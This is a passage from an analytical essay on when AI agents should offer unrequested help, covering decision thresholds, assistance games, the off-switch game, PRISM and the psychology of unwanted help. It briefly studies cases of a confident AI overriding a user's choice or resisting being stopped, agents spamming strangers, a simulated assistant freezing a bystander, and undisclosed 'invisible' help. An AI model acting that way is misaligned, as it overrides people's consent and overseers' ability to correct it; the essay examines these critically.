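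Recipients had not asked for the letters either. About 20 letters went out for each extra person who enrolled, so if each took two minutes to read, recipients spent 40 minutes reading for every extra enrolment. That seems a small burden in return for help with months of groceries. It stays small because only one programme sent letters. If every operator publicised its own agent this way, the inbox problem would return. Posters and notices on websites that people already visit would take less of their attention but reach fewer of them.

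Publicity doesn't necessarily reach the people who need help most. Those who enrolled because of the letters or the assistance had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without prompting. An agent service that advertised online might have the same problem, since the people who saw the notice and filled in the form would tend to be those already managing well.

It may be better for a trusted intermediary to offer an agent's help. A librarian who helps someone with a confusing tax form could mention that an agent can check it, and the person could sign up on the spot or say no to somebody she knows. The librarian shouldn't pass the person's name to the agent, because that would disclose her difficulty and replace her consent with someone else's. A software foundation could similarly collect AI-written fixes, test them, and offer each project the few that matter. Somebody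 would have to pay for that work, which maintainers now do unpaid.

Warnings are the hardest case for a strict opt-in rule. The shop owner with exposed customer records probably has no security.txt file and hasn't signed up for anything, so an agent that followed the rule wouldn't warn her. A supporter could make an exception for serious harm and keep opt-in for favours, much as Shiffrin treats preventing harm differently from giving a pure benefit. But recipients don't always want the exception. During July, the curl project used its reporting page to tell people who had found possible security flaws to come back in August.

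## The case for inferring who wants help

An agent that finds a shop owner's exposed customer records can work out that she would want to know. Supporters of inference think a good helper makes this kind of judgement all the time. A good waiter, for example, refills glasses without asking and keeps away from a table where two people are arguing.

An agent that could accurately infer who wants help would reach people who want it but never opt in, bother fewer people who don't want it, and rarely need to ask. The difficulty is how the agent could make that judgement, and how much it would have to know about people to do so.

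### Acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early attempt to infer who wants help, which ran inside Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something in response. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

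Horvitz considers four outcomes, since the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Acting is better than waiting when the probability that she wants the help is above

*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

where *b* is how much the help benefits a user who wants it and *c* is how much it harms one who doesn't. If opening the calendar saves ten seconds of clicking when she wants it and wastes five when she doesn't, LookOut should act above 33%. If she is concentrating on something else and the distraction would cost her 20 seconds, the threshold rises to 67%. It falls if she is in a hurry and the saved time matters more.

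Asking adds a second threshold. The program waits below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between. (The earlier example in which asking was best between 10% and 95% has this structure.)

Much of LookOut's design was meant to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. It gave users longer to read long messages before stepping in, and if they ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler". Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

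### Learning what someone values

LookOut had only one goal to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a more general model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what she values. If the robot sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

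When the two take turns, the game runs like this:

1. The robot starts with several guesses about what the human wants and gives each a probability.
2. The human does something, and the robot sees it.
3. The robot raises the probability of the guesses that made her action likely and lowers the others.
4. It does whatever it now expects to be best for her, counting the value of what it could still learn.

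*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person building one of two shapes out of blocks. Suppose the robot initially assigns each shape a 50% probability. If people building the first shape put the next block at the side 80% of the time, and people building the second do so 20% of the time, then seeing the person put a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape to 80%.

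The update is only as good as the robot's idea of how people behave. The AI Village's agents misjudged this when they took silence as a good sign. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to a helper that doesn't know what a player is building in Minecraft, and that helper also needs a model of how the player will respond.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that people can get better help from a robot by acting partly to teach it what they want. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she makes two paperclips, because she likes them slightly more, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 47.8 to her. If she makes one of each, to show that she values them almost equally, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth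 51.

She can do this only because she knows the robot is watching. Rob Pike didn't know that an agent was about to thank him, so he had no reason to leave it any hints.

### Why an unsure agent defers

An agent that infers what people want could still be overbearing if it trusted its guesses too much. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. Acting is worth *U* to her, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she chooses well, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

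Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting regardless. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

In the earlier example, help is worth 10 to someone who wants it and −20 to someone who doesn't. If there is a 60% chance that she wants it, the expected benefit of helping is 6 and the expected harm is 8, so waiting for her answer gains 6. At 97%, the benefit is 9.7 and the harm is 0.6, so waiting gains only 0.6. The robot should still wait under the model, which assumes that asking is no burden, but a gain that small wouldn't outweigh the burden of asking in that example. So the model supports asking less as the agent learns, at least if the agent needs only information and not permission.

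The argument also depends on the human deciding well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. More generally, a robot that is certain what someone wants has a reason to defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

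An assistant might hold back a user's resignation letter because it is confident about what she wants and thinks she is in no state to choose. Making the assistant less certain would protect her decision, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot does less good when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

### PRISM's rule for speaking up

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turn this kind of reasoning into a rule for agents built on language models. Their agent follows what a user is doing and, at each step, either makes a suggestion or stays silent. It makes the suggestion if

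*p*_accept ≥ *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *p*_need × *C*_FN)

where:

- *p*_accept is the agent's estimate of the probability that the user would accept the suggestion;
- *p*_need is its estimate of the probability that the user needs help;
- *C*_FA is the cost of a false alarm, a suggestion that the user doesn't accept;
- *C*_FN is the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), when the agent stays silent although the user needs help and would have accepted it.

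Under the rule, the agent speaks when the expected loss from speaking, (1 − *p*_accept) × *C*_FA, is no greater than the expected loss from staying silent, *p*_accept × *p*_need × *C*_FN.

| Case | *C*_FA | *C*_FN | *p*_need | Lowest *p*_accept at which the agent speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important help, probably needed | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Important help, probably not needed | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
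| Thank-you note | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Missing a thank-you note does people very little harm, so under these assumptions, an agent should send one only if it is at least 95% sure the recipient would welcome it. That would rule out nearly all of the Village's emails, probably including the one Laurie Blake enjoyed. The result depends on the assumption that an unwanted note does ten times as much harm as missing a wanted one. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 67%, and anyone impressed by the experiments on hot chocolate and cupcakes might set it lower.

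Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and daily activities. Three AI models voted on whether the user needed help and would have accepted it, and their verdicts matched the majority view of seven volunteers on 89% of a sample. About 23% of PRISM's suggestions were false alarms, compared with 50% for an earlier agent designed for the same test and 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model PRISM's agent had learned from. PRISM still caught 99% of the times when help was wanted. The comparison models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all old, so the results show little about how PRISM would compare with the models of late 2026.

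A threshold that varied with *p*_need did worse than a fixed one when Fu and colleagues tried it on a model without PRISM's training. They scored each rule out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of the agent's suggestions that were wanted with the share of occasions for wanted help that the agent caught. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7, and the varying threshold scored 70.3. They attribute this to poor calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives things a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. If they are right, a fixed threshold is safer until the agent's estimates are well calibrated.

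A simpler explanation may be that the low score is partly due to a reversed formula in the code. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues write that all their reported results use a threshold of *p*_need × *C*_FN / (*C*_FA + *p*_need × *C*_FN), which rises as need increases. With the costs for important help, an agent using this formula would have to be 71% confident before helping someone who probably needs it, but only 38% confident before helping someone who probably doesn't. If the results do use this version, the experiments didn't test the rule in the main text.

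### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers want agents to be useful without inferring what people want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an agent could instead increase a person's control over her surroundings, which they call empowerment. They also tested this with users. An assistant might, for example, clear the boxes blocking a hallway without knowing which room she is heading for.

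*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures a person's empowerment by the mutual information between her present action and the later state of the world, which is how much knowing her action helps predict that state. If every door is locked, her choice makes no difference and the measure is zero. If she is equally likely to pick any of the open doors, the measure is one bit with two doors and two bits with four. The assistant tries to keep the sum of this measure over time high.

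A test in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, paired AI assistants with a simulated human. In a cramped kitchen, an assistant designed to empower the human scored 91, one that moved at random scored 69, and one that tried to infer the human's goals scored 39. So an assistant that misjudges someone's goals can do worse than one that acts at random.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to code completion. They trained an assistant to write only the code that a language model found predictable and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. Eighteen people tried it alongside an ordinary assistant whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (word fragments), and 78% preferred the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and its suggestions were about half as long.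 It still guesses the next few words, but it doesn't try to guess the purpose of the program.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. The measure also leaves out the effort of considering an option. A pull request gives a maintainer the option of merging it, but she has to spend half an hour reviewing it before she can sensibly do so.

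### People who happen to be nearby

Empowering one person can also take control away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few meeting rooms, so her team can't find anywhere to meet.

Researchers simulated a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way. They trained some assistants to widen the user's options and others to infer her goal. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less influence over what happened than with an assistant that moved at random. They tried 100 layouts for each level of ability.

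| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: widening the user's options | Bystander lost influence: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two differences could be due to chance, but the last two are large. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

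Giving equal weight to the bystander's options raised the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did worse. A small grid differs greatly from an open-source project, but the incentive is similar. The operator of MJ Rathbun wanted code fixed without being disturbed, and that goal gave the agent no reason to consider the maintainers' time.

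### Accepting help and benefiting from it

Agents can easily count how often people accept their help, but learning from that number can badly mislead them. When Fu and colleagues made PRISM ignore need and consider only acceptance, false alarms rose to 62.5% of its suggestions. They attribute this to users often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. PRISM's rule has a related gap, since it doesn't penalize help that a user accepts but doesn't need.

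Ellis and colleagues noticed that programmers sometimes accept code that looks right but contains a bug. In their simulated tests they therefore gave an assistant credit only if the finished program worked, and reduced the credit for everything the programmer had to read or write:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The assistant scores 0.82 if a programmer writes 200 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions to reach a working program. It scores 0.55 if she reads 5,000 tokens for the same result. An agent that sends emails or pull requests could be scored in a similar way, with the recipient's reading time included.

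People's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what they need. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework although she wants to master the subject. An agent that learned only from her behaviour would offer to do more of the homework. The researchers built an agent called Dawn that looks for the motives behind what people do, and 12 participants found its proposed actions better at addressing their underlying needs. But acting on a motive the user hasn't expressed comes close to the private guesswork that OpenAI's Model Spec warns against, so it would be safer for Dawn to offer its conclusions as suggestions than to act on them.

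### What the agent has to watch

Dawn learned about its participants by observing their computers for at least four days each. LookOut read every message its users opened. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) measured people's mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin to tell when they were struggling with a survey question.

Among 32 participants, offering explanations at the right moments raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%, compared with deliberately mistimed or random help. The rate at which the system missed someone who needed help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications, so a system that waited for requests would have missed most confused people.

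To guess better who wants help, an agent will usually have to observe people more closely. This is awkward for people who want to be left alone, because the agent may have to watch them to find that out. Many users would agree to be watched in return for a good enough assistant, but then the agent is relying on an opt-in after all. A user's agreement also doesn't cover the friends and colleagues whose messages appear on her screen.

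Keeping the data on the user's own device and deleting it quickly would reduce the risk of leaks. But it wouldn't help someone who objects to an agent inferring her moods and motives at all.

### Guessing about strangers

Most of these methods assume that the agent can see what a person does and how she responds. An agent writing to a stranger may have only a name, an address and some public work. If it knows nothing that distinguishes one maintainer from another, it has to treat them all alike. With the costs for important help and a *p*_need of 0.5, PRISM's threshold is 0.4. If half of the maintainers accept such fixes, the agent would write to all of them, which is the same as helping everyone. If a third do, it would write to none and miss those who would have welcomed a fix.

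An agent can better infer who wants help by reading what people have made public. A software project's contribution guide may settle the question, and its record of accepting or closing AI-written fixes is useful evidence. Looking these up takes none of the maintainer's time, unlike asking her. But if she is saving a bug for a student, she probably hasn't announced it. If the agent searches her blog and social media for clues, it is compiling a profile of a stranger to decide whether to do her a favour, and she might mind that more than an email asking whether she wants help.

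Strangers also have no say in the costs an agent uses to decide whether to act. A LookOut user who found the program annoying could raise its thresholds, but a maintainer can't adjust *C*_FA in somebody else's agent, even if its operator has forgotten to count the time the maintainer spends reviewing.

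## Why people resist help they did not request

PRISM's rule uses one number, the penalty for a false alarm, to represent everything people dislike about unwanted help. That number may be enough to decide when to speak, but it doesn't show how to make the help less unpleasant. A person might turn down a favour because it takes a decision away from her, because it suggests that she can't cope, or because she doesn't want to owe anyone anything. Psychologists have studied these reasons for more than fifty years, mostly in separate experiments on people helping people. Distinguishing the reasons matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

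### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide the process into four steps:

1. A person believes she is free to do something.
2. Something threatens that freedom or removes it.
3. She feels reactance, the motivation to win the freedom back.
4. She tries to restore it, often by doing whatever someone has told her not to do. She may also turn against the person who threatened it.

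For a person to resist help because it takes away a freedom, she has to know about the freedom and feel able to use it. An assistant that renames a user's temporary files probably doesn't take away a decision she thought of as hers, but one that reorders her to-do list may well.

People can resist being pushed even towards something they already wanted. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) retells Brehm's example of Mr Smith, who usually plays golf on Sundays but sometimes potters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him that he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he finds he would much rather be in the workshop. Reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom is threatened, may also be why a colleague who would gladly lend a book resents someone borrowing it without asking.

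Favours can also threaten freedom. Brehm and Ann Cole tested this in 1966 with 60 male students, who came to a laboratory to rate their first impressions of another student. In half of the sessions, the other student, who was secretly working for the researchers, left and brought back a soft drink for the participant. Later the experimenter gave the other student a pile of papers to sort, and the researchers recorded whether the participant helped.

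| | Helped, no drink | Helped, after a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings seemed unimportant | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Ratings seemed important | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Brehm and Cole argue that a participant who had to give an honest and important rating didn't want to be in the other student's debt, and that refusing to help was a way to stay independent. The groups were very small, so the drop from seven helpers to two could easily be chance (p is about 0.11), but the reversal between the two rows is much harder to explain by chance.

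A maintainer is in a similar position if an agent fixes a bug for her and then submits a second, more doubtful change. She has to judge the second change on its merits, and the earlier favour makes that slightly more awkward.

### Advice that pushes people the other way

Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested for reactance to advice in four experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 130 students compared four recipes for a granola bar. Bar C tasted better than bar B and had fewer calories, and bar A was also a sensible choice. The students then read a recommendation from either the magazine Health and Fitness or a participant in a taste test at a shopping mall.

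When the magazine strongly recommended bar C, 71% of the students chose it, but 93% chose it when the magazine strongly recommended against it. The students advised against it also found the decision harder and were much less satisfied with the experience (4.7 out of 10, compared with 8.8). The shopper's advice made no significant difference, so expertise seems to have made the advice harder to ignore without making the students follow it.

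The second experiment, with 90 students, tested whether a threat to freedom caused this resistance. Some students expected that they might receive samples of the bar they chose, while others expected a bar picked at random. After the magazine advised against bar C, 95% of the first group chose it, compared with 44% of the second. Reactance theory predicts this difference, because advice threatens people's freedom to choose only if their choice affects what they get.

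The last two experiments used a questionnaire to measure how prone each student was to reactance, with items such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". When the magazine advised against bar C, 79% of the more reactant half chose it, but only 36% of the others did. In a similar test with small cars, 92% of the more reactant students chose the car that an expert had warned against, compared with about 52% of the rest.

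These averages can make the backlash look more widespread than it was. In the third experiment, 58% of all students chose bar C after the warning, the same share as after the recommendation, because the warning put some students off and attracted others, and the two effects cancelled out. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that critics think scales like the one in the questionnaire explain little and may only measure how people feel.

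The larger problem for unrequested help is that none of the students in the four experiments had asked for advice. The experiments show that people can rebel against an expert who contradicts an obvious preference, but not that they would have rebelled less if they had asked for the expert's opinion. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* comes closer to testing this, because it separates asking for advice from wanting it. Advice had better outcomes when people wanted it. People who hadn't asked for advice also rated it less useful, and were less likely to follow it, than people who had. The evidence came from a survey of recent conversations and from hypothetical scenarios.

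Brehm's reactance theory has better support than the small early experiments could provide. *Pushing Reactance Theory*, a web-based experiment with 955 people, compared the theory with its logical alternatives in the context of advice and found that Brehm's version fitted the data best.

Reactance can also build up over time. *Promotion Reactance* (Kivetz, 2005) cites earlier research in which a threat with implications for future decisions aroused more reactance than an isolated one. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which someone who is still annoyed by one threat becomes more sensitive to the next. If so, an assistant's fifth suggestion of the morning may bother its user more than the first, even if it is just as good. A model that assigns the same penalty to every false alarm does not account for this.

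Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that a shop may do better to make no recommendation than to contradict a customer's favourite, even when the shop knows the favourite is a worse choice. That is reasonable when little is at stake, as in a choice between granola bars, but an agent should speak up if its user is about to install malicious software. Even then, it might do better to describe what the software does than to tell her not to install it.

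### What help implies about the person

Self-threat can occur without any loss of freedom. A colleague who says "I can do the sums for you, if you like" leaves the choice open, but may also imply that the other person is bad at sums.

The standard account is a model that Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna published in 1982. They argue that most help carries both a supportive message (someone cares about you) and a threatening one (you are inferior or dependent). Which message dominates for the recipient depends on the help, the helper, the recipient and the setting. Recipients who find the help mainly supportive feel good and accept it gladly. Those who find it mainly threatening feel worse, think less of the helper, and try harder to manage without help.

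Help that threatens people's self-esteem can also make them more independent. In Fisher and Nadler's *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, participants who received aid from someone with plenty to spare thought less of themselves than participants who received none, but they also tended to do more to help themselves.

Fisher and Nadler, in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, found that aid lowered people's self-esteem when it came from someone similar to them and raised it when it came from someone dissimilar. The usual explanation is that people compare themselves with helpers who are like them. A beginner at chess may feel hurt when another beginner corrects her, but she learns little about herself when a grandmaster does.

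*Receiving instrumental support at work* (Deelstra et al., 2003) describes an experiment with 48 temporary administrative workers. The researchers imposed practical help on the workers in situations where they needed it to different degrees, and measured their feelings about themselves and the interaction, as well as their physical responses. Imposed help produced negative reactions unless workers faced a problem they couldn't solve, in which case their reaction was only neutral.

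These reactions are stronger evidence than reactions to an imagined scenario, because the help actually happened, but 48 people is a small sample. The reactions also don't measure how useful the help was. Someone stuck on an impossible problem may get home an hour earlier because a colleague stepped in, and still not enjoy being helped.

*When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (Maryland Smith, 2021) describes four studies in which Dana Harari, Michael Parke and Jennifer Carson Marr compared requested and unrequested help. Two were experiments with simulated workplace scenarios, one had workers reflect on their own experiences, and one was a field study of consultants at a multinational firm. In all four, people found unrequested help more threatening when it came from a higher-status coworker, and they thought worse of the helper as a result. Marr says that help from a peer can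 also be threatening, but that help from a subordinate isn't. She adds that people who feel threatened are less likely to accept the help, although they probably need it.

Scenarios let researchers control exactly what the helper does, but people may be wrong about how they would react. In a field study, researchers don't control who gets help, and managers may offer it mostly to people who are already struggling and unhappy. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that they produce similar results.

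*When help is not wanted*, a survey by Schulz, Fay and colleagues, links unwanted help at work to frustrated needs for autonomy and competence, and to more brooding about work afterwards. But PsyPost's *Unwanted help is frustrating, study finds* notes that the survey can't establish cause and effect. It also notes that the researchers didn't record whether people accepted the help, so the survey can't show whether those who refused it felt better.

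### Answers and hints

If help threatens people by making them look incapable, helping them solve the problem themselves might be better. Nadler distinguishes dependency-oriented help, which supplies the full solution, from autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the means to find one. For example, an agent could rewrite a student's broken program or point to the line where it fails. In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002), Nadler treats help between groups as partly a matter of status, since a group that keeps supplying solutions also keeps the other group dependent on it.

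*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) tested this distinction in three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. Each child solved six visual puzzles on a computer and was told, whatever their real score, that three answers were right. The computer then told each child that a researcher had decided what they needed for the seventh puzzle, either the correct answer, a hint or no help.

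Across the experiments combined, children who got the answer rated their ability at the puzzles 0.32 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got no help. Children who got a hint rated theirs 0.29 points lower, so hints lowered confidence about as much as answers did. Both groups also thought they had needed more help.

Children disliked being given the answer more than being given a hint. Of the 202 who were given the answer, 53 later misreported what help they had received, including 32 who said they had received none. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that the children were ashamed, but they didn't measure shame.

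In the third experiment, children chose four more puzzles, each either easy or difficult. Those who had received either kind of help chose, on average, about 0.75 fewer difficult puzzles than those who had received none. This is the opposite of the extra effort that Fisher and Nadler saw in adults. But the helped children didn't give up any sooner on an impossible puzzle, so help seems to have made them more cautious but not less persistent.

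Only the first experiment clearly showed a loss of confidence on its own. In the second, run over Zoom during the pandemic, the researchers found no effect on confidence or on the choice of puzzles. They attribute this to distraction and the lack of face-to-face contact, which is plausible but untested. They also note that the Netherlands is an individualistic country where adults teach children to be self-reliant, so children elsewhere might mind help less.

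Another reason to be careful with the hint result is that every child who received help was also told that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided they needed it. Hearing this could have lowered their confidence even if no help had followed. An experiment that gave every child the same hint, but told only some of them that they had been judged to need it, would separate the two effects. For now, it seems sensible for an agent to leave out phrases like "I noticed you were struggling".

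A hint can also be more insulting than direct help. Parece, Ullman and Schulz suggest in *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring* that guiding a person step by step through a task she already knows how to do may be especially condescending. An experienced programmer who has made a typing mistake would probably prefer that someone just fix it.

### Debts

A recipient who feels free and capable may still feel that she owes something. In the best-known experiment on this, run by Dennis Regan in 1971, a student working for Regan bought some participants a Coke and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets from him. Those who had received the Coke bought about twice as many as the others. The experiment resembles Brehm and Cole's, but the favour had the opposite effect. *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) reports a study of 166 students,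 some of whom received a small favour before a request. The favour made them more likely to comply, even when the person who had done it wouldn't find out whether they had.

So a favour can make people more helpful or less, and Brehm and Cole's table suggests why. A participant could repay the drink freely if the ratings didn't matter, but if they did, the debt interfered with something he wanted to do impartially. An operator who sees people repay an agent's favours with thanks and merged pull requests might conclude that they liked the favours, but some may just have felt obliged.

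Research on repayment suggests that an agent may not prevent this by asking for nothing in return, as GPT-5.2 did with its "no reply needed" email. In a 1975 study by Kenneth Gergen and colleagues, male students in the United States, Sweden and Japan played a gambling game, and another player sent them chips when they were losing. Some students could keep the chips, some had to return the same number later, and some had to repay more than they had received. In all three countries, students liked the donor who wanted an equal number back more than the one who wanted nothing. Parece and colleagues also list having no opportunity to repay among the things that make help threatening.

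Marr advises people who want to help a colleague without being asked to present the help as a favour that the colleague will repay or has already earned. This is good advice for two people who work together for years, but an agent and a stranger usually have no relationship in which to repay anything. Inventing an exchange ("you can return the favour by starring our project") would turn the help into a sales technique.

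### Help that the recipient does not notice

If people feel belittled or indebted because they know they were helped, one solution is to help them without their noticing. Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler found evidence for this in a 2000 study of couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. Each evening for about a month, both partners recorded whether they had given or received emotional support. Support that the examinee noticed was associated with a more depressed mood. Examinees did best when their partners reported giving support that the examinees did not report receiving.

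A diary study can't rule out that partners gave more obvious support on the worst days, although the researchers allowed for the examinee's earlier mood. Bolger and David Amarel therefore ran experiments, published in 2007, in which women expected to give a speech in front of an audience. Another student, working for the researchers, either gave the participant direct advice or asked the experimenter a question whose answer contained the same advice. The indirect advice reduced the women's distress, while the direct advice had no effect or increased it. The last experiment suggested that obvious support backfired when it implied that the woman couldn't manage alone.

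Later research has limited this conclusion. Yuthika Girme, Nickola Overall and Jeffry Simpson reported in 2013 that visible emotional support did benefit people who were very distressed. It seems that someone in serious trouble needs to know that someone cares, while a person who is only nervous may mostly take the support as a sign that she looks nervous.

An agent can easily give invisible help. It could correct the errors in a user's spreadsheet overnight and never mention it, or draft a question that leads her to a solution and let her think she had found it alone. Both might protect her confidence. But she can't refuse help she doesn't know about, or catch the agent's mistakes in it. If the agent changes a figure that was right, nobody will look for the error. Invisible help also works by giving her a slightly false picture of her abilities. That did little harm to a student giving one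 speech, but an accountant who received such help for a year might take on work she couldn't do.

Not announcing help is different from hiding it, though. A spellchecker that fixes "teh" without comment embarrasses nobody, and the user knows it is switched on. An agent could also make corrections without announcing them if the user has agreed to that kind of correction and can look up every change in a log. It should also answer truthfully if she asks whether it helped. These conditions make the help more visible, and nobody in Bolger's experiments had agreed to anything in advance, so the benefit may be smaller than in those experiments.

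None of this works for strangers. If an agent submitted code under a human's name to spare the maintainers' feelings or improve the code's chances of acceptance, it would evade the disclosure rules many projects have adopted.

### What softens resistance

A simple way to reduce reactance is to remind people that they can say no, for example by adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that this technique raised compliance in most settings, though less when people didn't have to decide immediately. *Free to Say No* (2017) added two field experiments, in which people were more willing to complete a survey or lend a stranger their phone after hearing "feel free to say no".

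These results are useful to people who want donations or favours, but they measure how many people say yes, which isn't what an agent with a benevolent goal should be trying to raise. If the phrase works by removing annoyance, people who would have liked the help can now accept it, and everyone is better off. If it works by making the speaker seem so considerate that refusing feels rude, more people will politely accept help they don't want. Compliance would rise in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by asking people a week later whether they were glad they had agreed. The studies also mostly concern requests that benefit the person asking, so it is uncertain how far they apply to offers.

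Rosenberg and colleagues describe other ways to reduce reactance. Words like "perhaps" and "maybe" provoke less of it than "must" and "should". Giving people two ways to follow advice works better than giving them one, as in a campaign against skin cancer that suggested either sunscreen or protective clothing. They also warn that reminding people they are free to choose can be useless or counterproductive if the reminder is too short or the message was already gentle. Writing "no pressure at all" in an email about something nobody would have felt pressed to do may make the reader think there was some pressure.

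Their advice about messengers conflicts with the research on self-threat. A message from someone similar, such as another parent instead of a doctor, tends to arouse less reactance. But Fisher and Nadler found that aid from someone similar was harder on people's self-esteem. Other remedies have similar drawbacks:

| Change to the help | What it should ease | What it may leave or make worse |
|---|---|---|
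| Make it easy to refuse | Reactance | The implied judgement of ability |
| Have a peer give it instead of an expert | Reactance | Self-threat, through comparison |
| Ask for a fair return | Debt | Reactance, if the person wanted no deal |
| Give a hint instead of the answer | Dependence | Self-threat, and the recipient's time |
| Keep it unnoticed | Self-threat and debt | Loss of consent, and undetected mistakes |

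Few experiments have compared these changes directly, so parts of the table are predictions. The table still suggests that an agent should choose its approach according to what is at stake for the user. When she is making a personal decision, the agent should take the most care to leave the choice to her. When she is working on something she is proud of, the wording matters more, and it would help to blame the difficulty on the task ("this file format trips up most people") rather than on her.

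### Why people still enjoy small kindnesses

In Kumar and Epley's experiments, strangers at an ice rink were very pleased to get a hot chocolate, but that gift lacked several features that can make people resist help. A hot drink does not imply that a skater is doing badly. She can easily refuse it, and she will probably never see the giver again, so she has little to repay. She could feel quite differently about the same drink if the giver had picked her out because she looked poor, or if she were about to judge his performance in a competition.

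Baker's dissertation, *The Right Support* (2025), gives some direct evidence that the kind of help and the helper's motives matter more than whether anyone asked. Baker presented 1,163 students with scenarios that varied whether the recipient had requested the help, whether it was empowering or disempowering, and whether the helper wanted to do good or to look good. Disempowering help and the helper's motives were the key predictors of whether people's needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships were met. Baker also surveyed 99 employees over five weeks and found that the perceived quality of the help was important for their wellbeing. The students were again reacting to imagined help, but the sample was far larger than in most of the earlier experiments.

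The two bodies of research also measure different things. Kumar and Epley asked people about their mood after a treat, while Deelstra, Sierksma and their colleagues interrupted people in the middle of a task and asked how they felt about their performance. A person could be touched that a colleague stayed late to help her and still feel worse about her own work.

Sierksma and Brummelman call the effects they found modest. Parece and colleagues asked 30 children aged six and seven how upset another child would be by unrequested help, on a scale from 0 (not upset) to 3 (very upset). Even at that age, the children expected someone who was good at the task to be more upset (0.9 on average) than someone who was new to it (0.5), but both averages were low.

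A thank-you email has most of the features that make a kindness welcome. It praises the recipient's ability, and he can delete it in a second without offending anyone. It requires nothing of him, although a conscientious person may feel he ought to reply. But it offers little besides warmth, so for it to be welcome, he also has to believe that someone meant it.

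## Whether help from a machine is received differently

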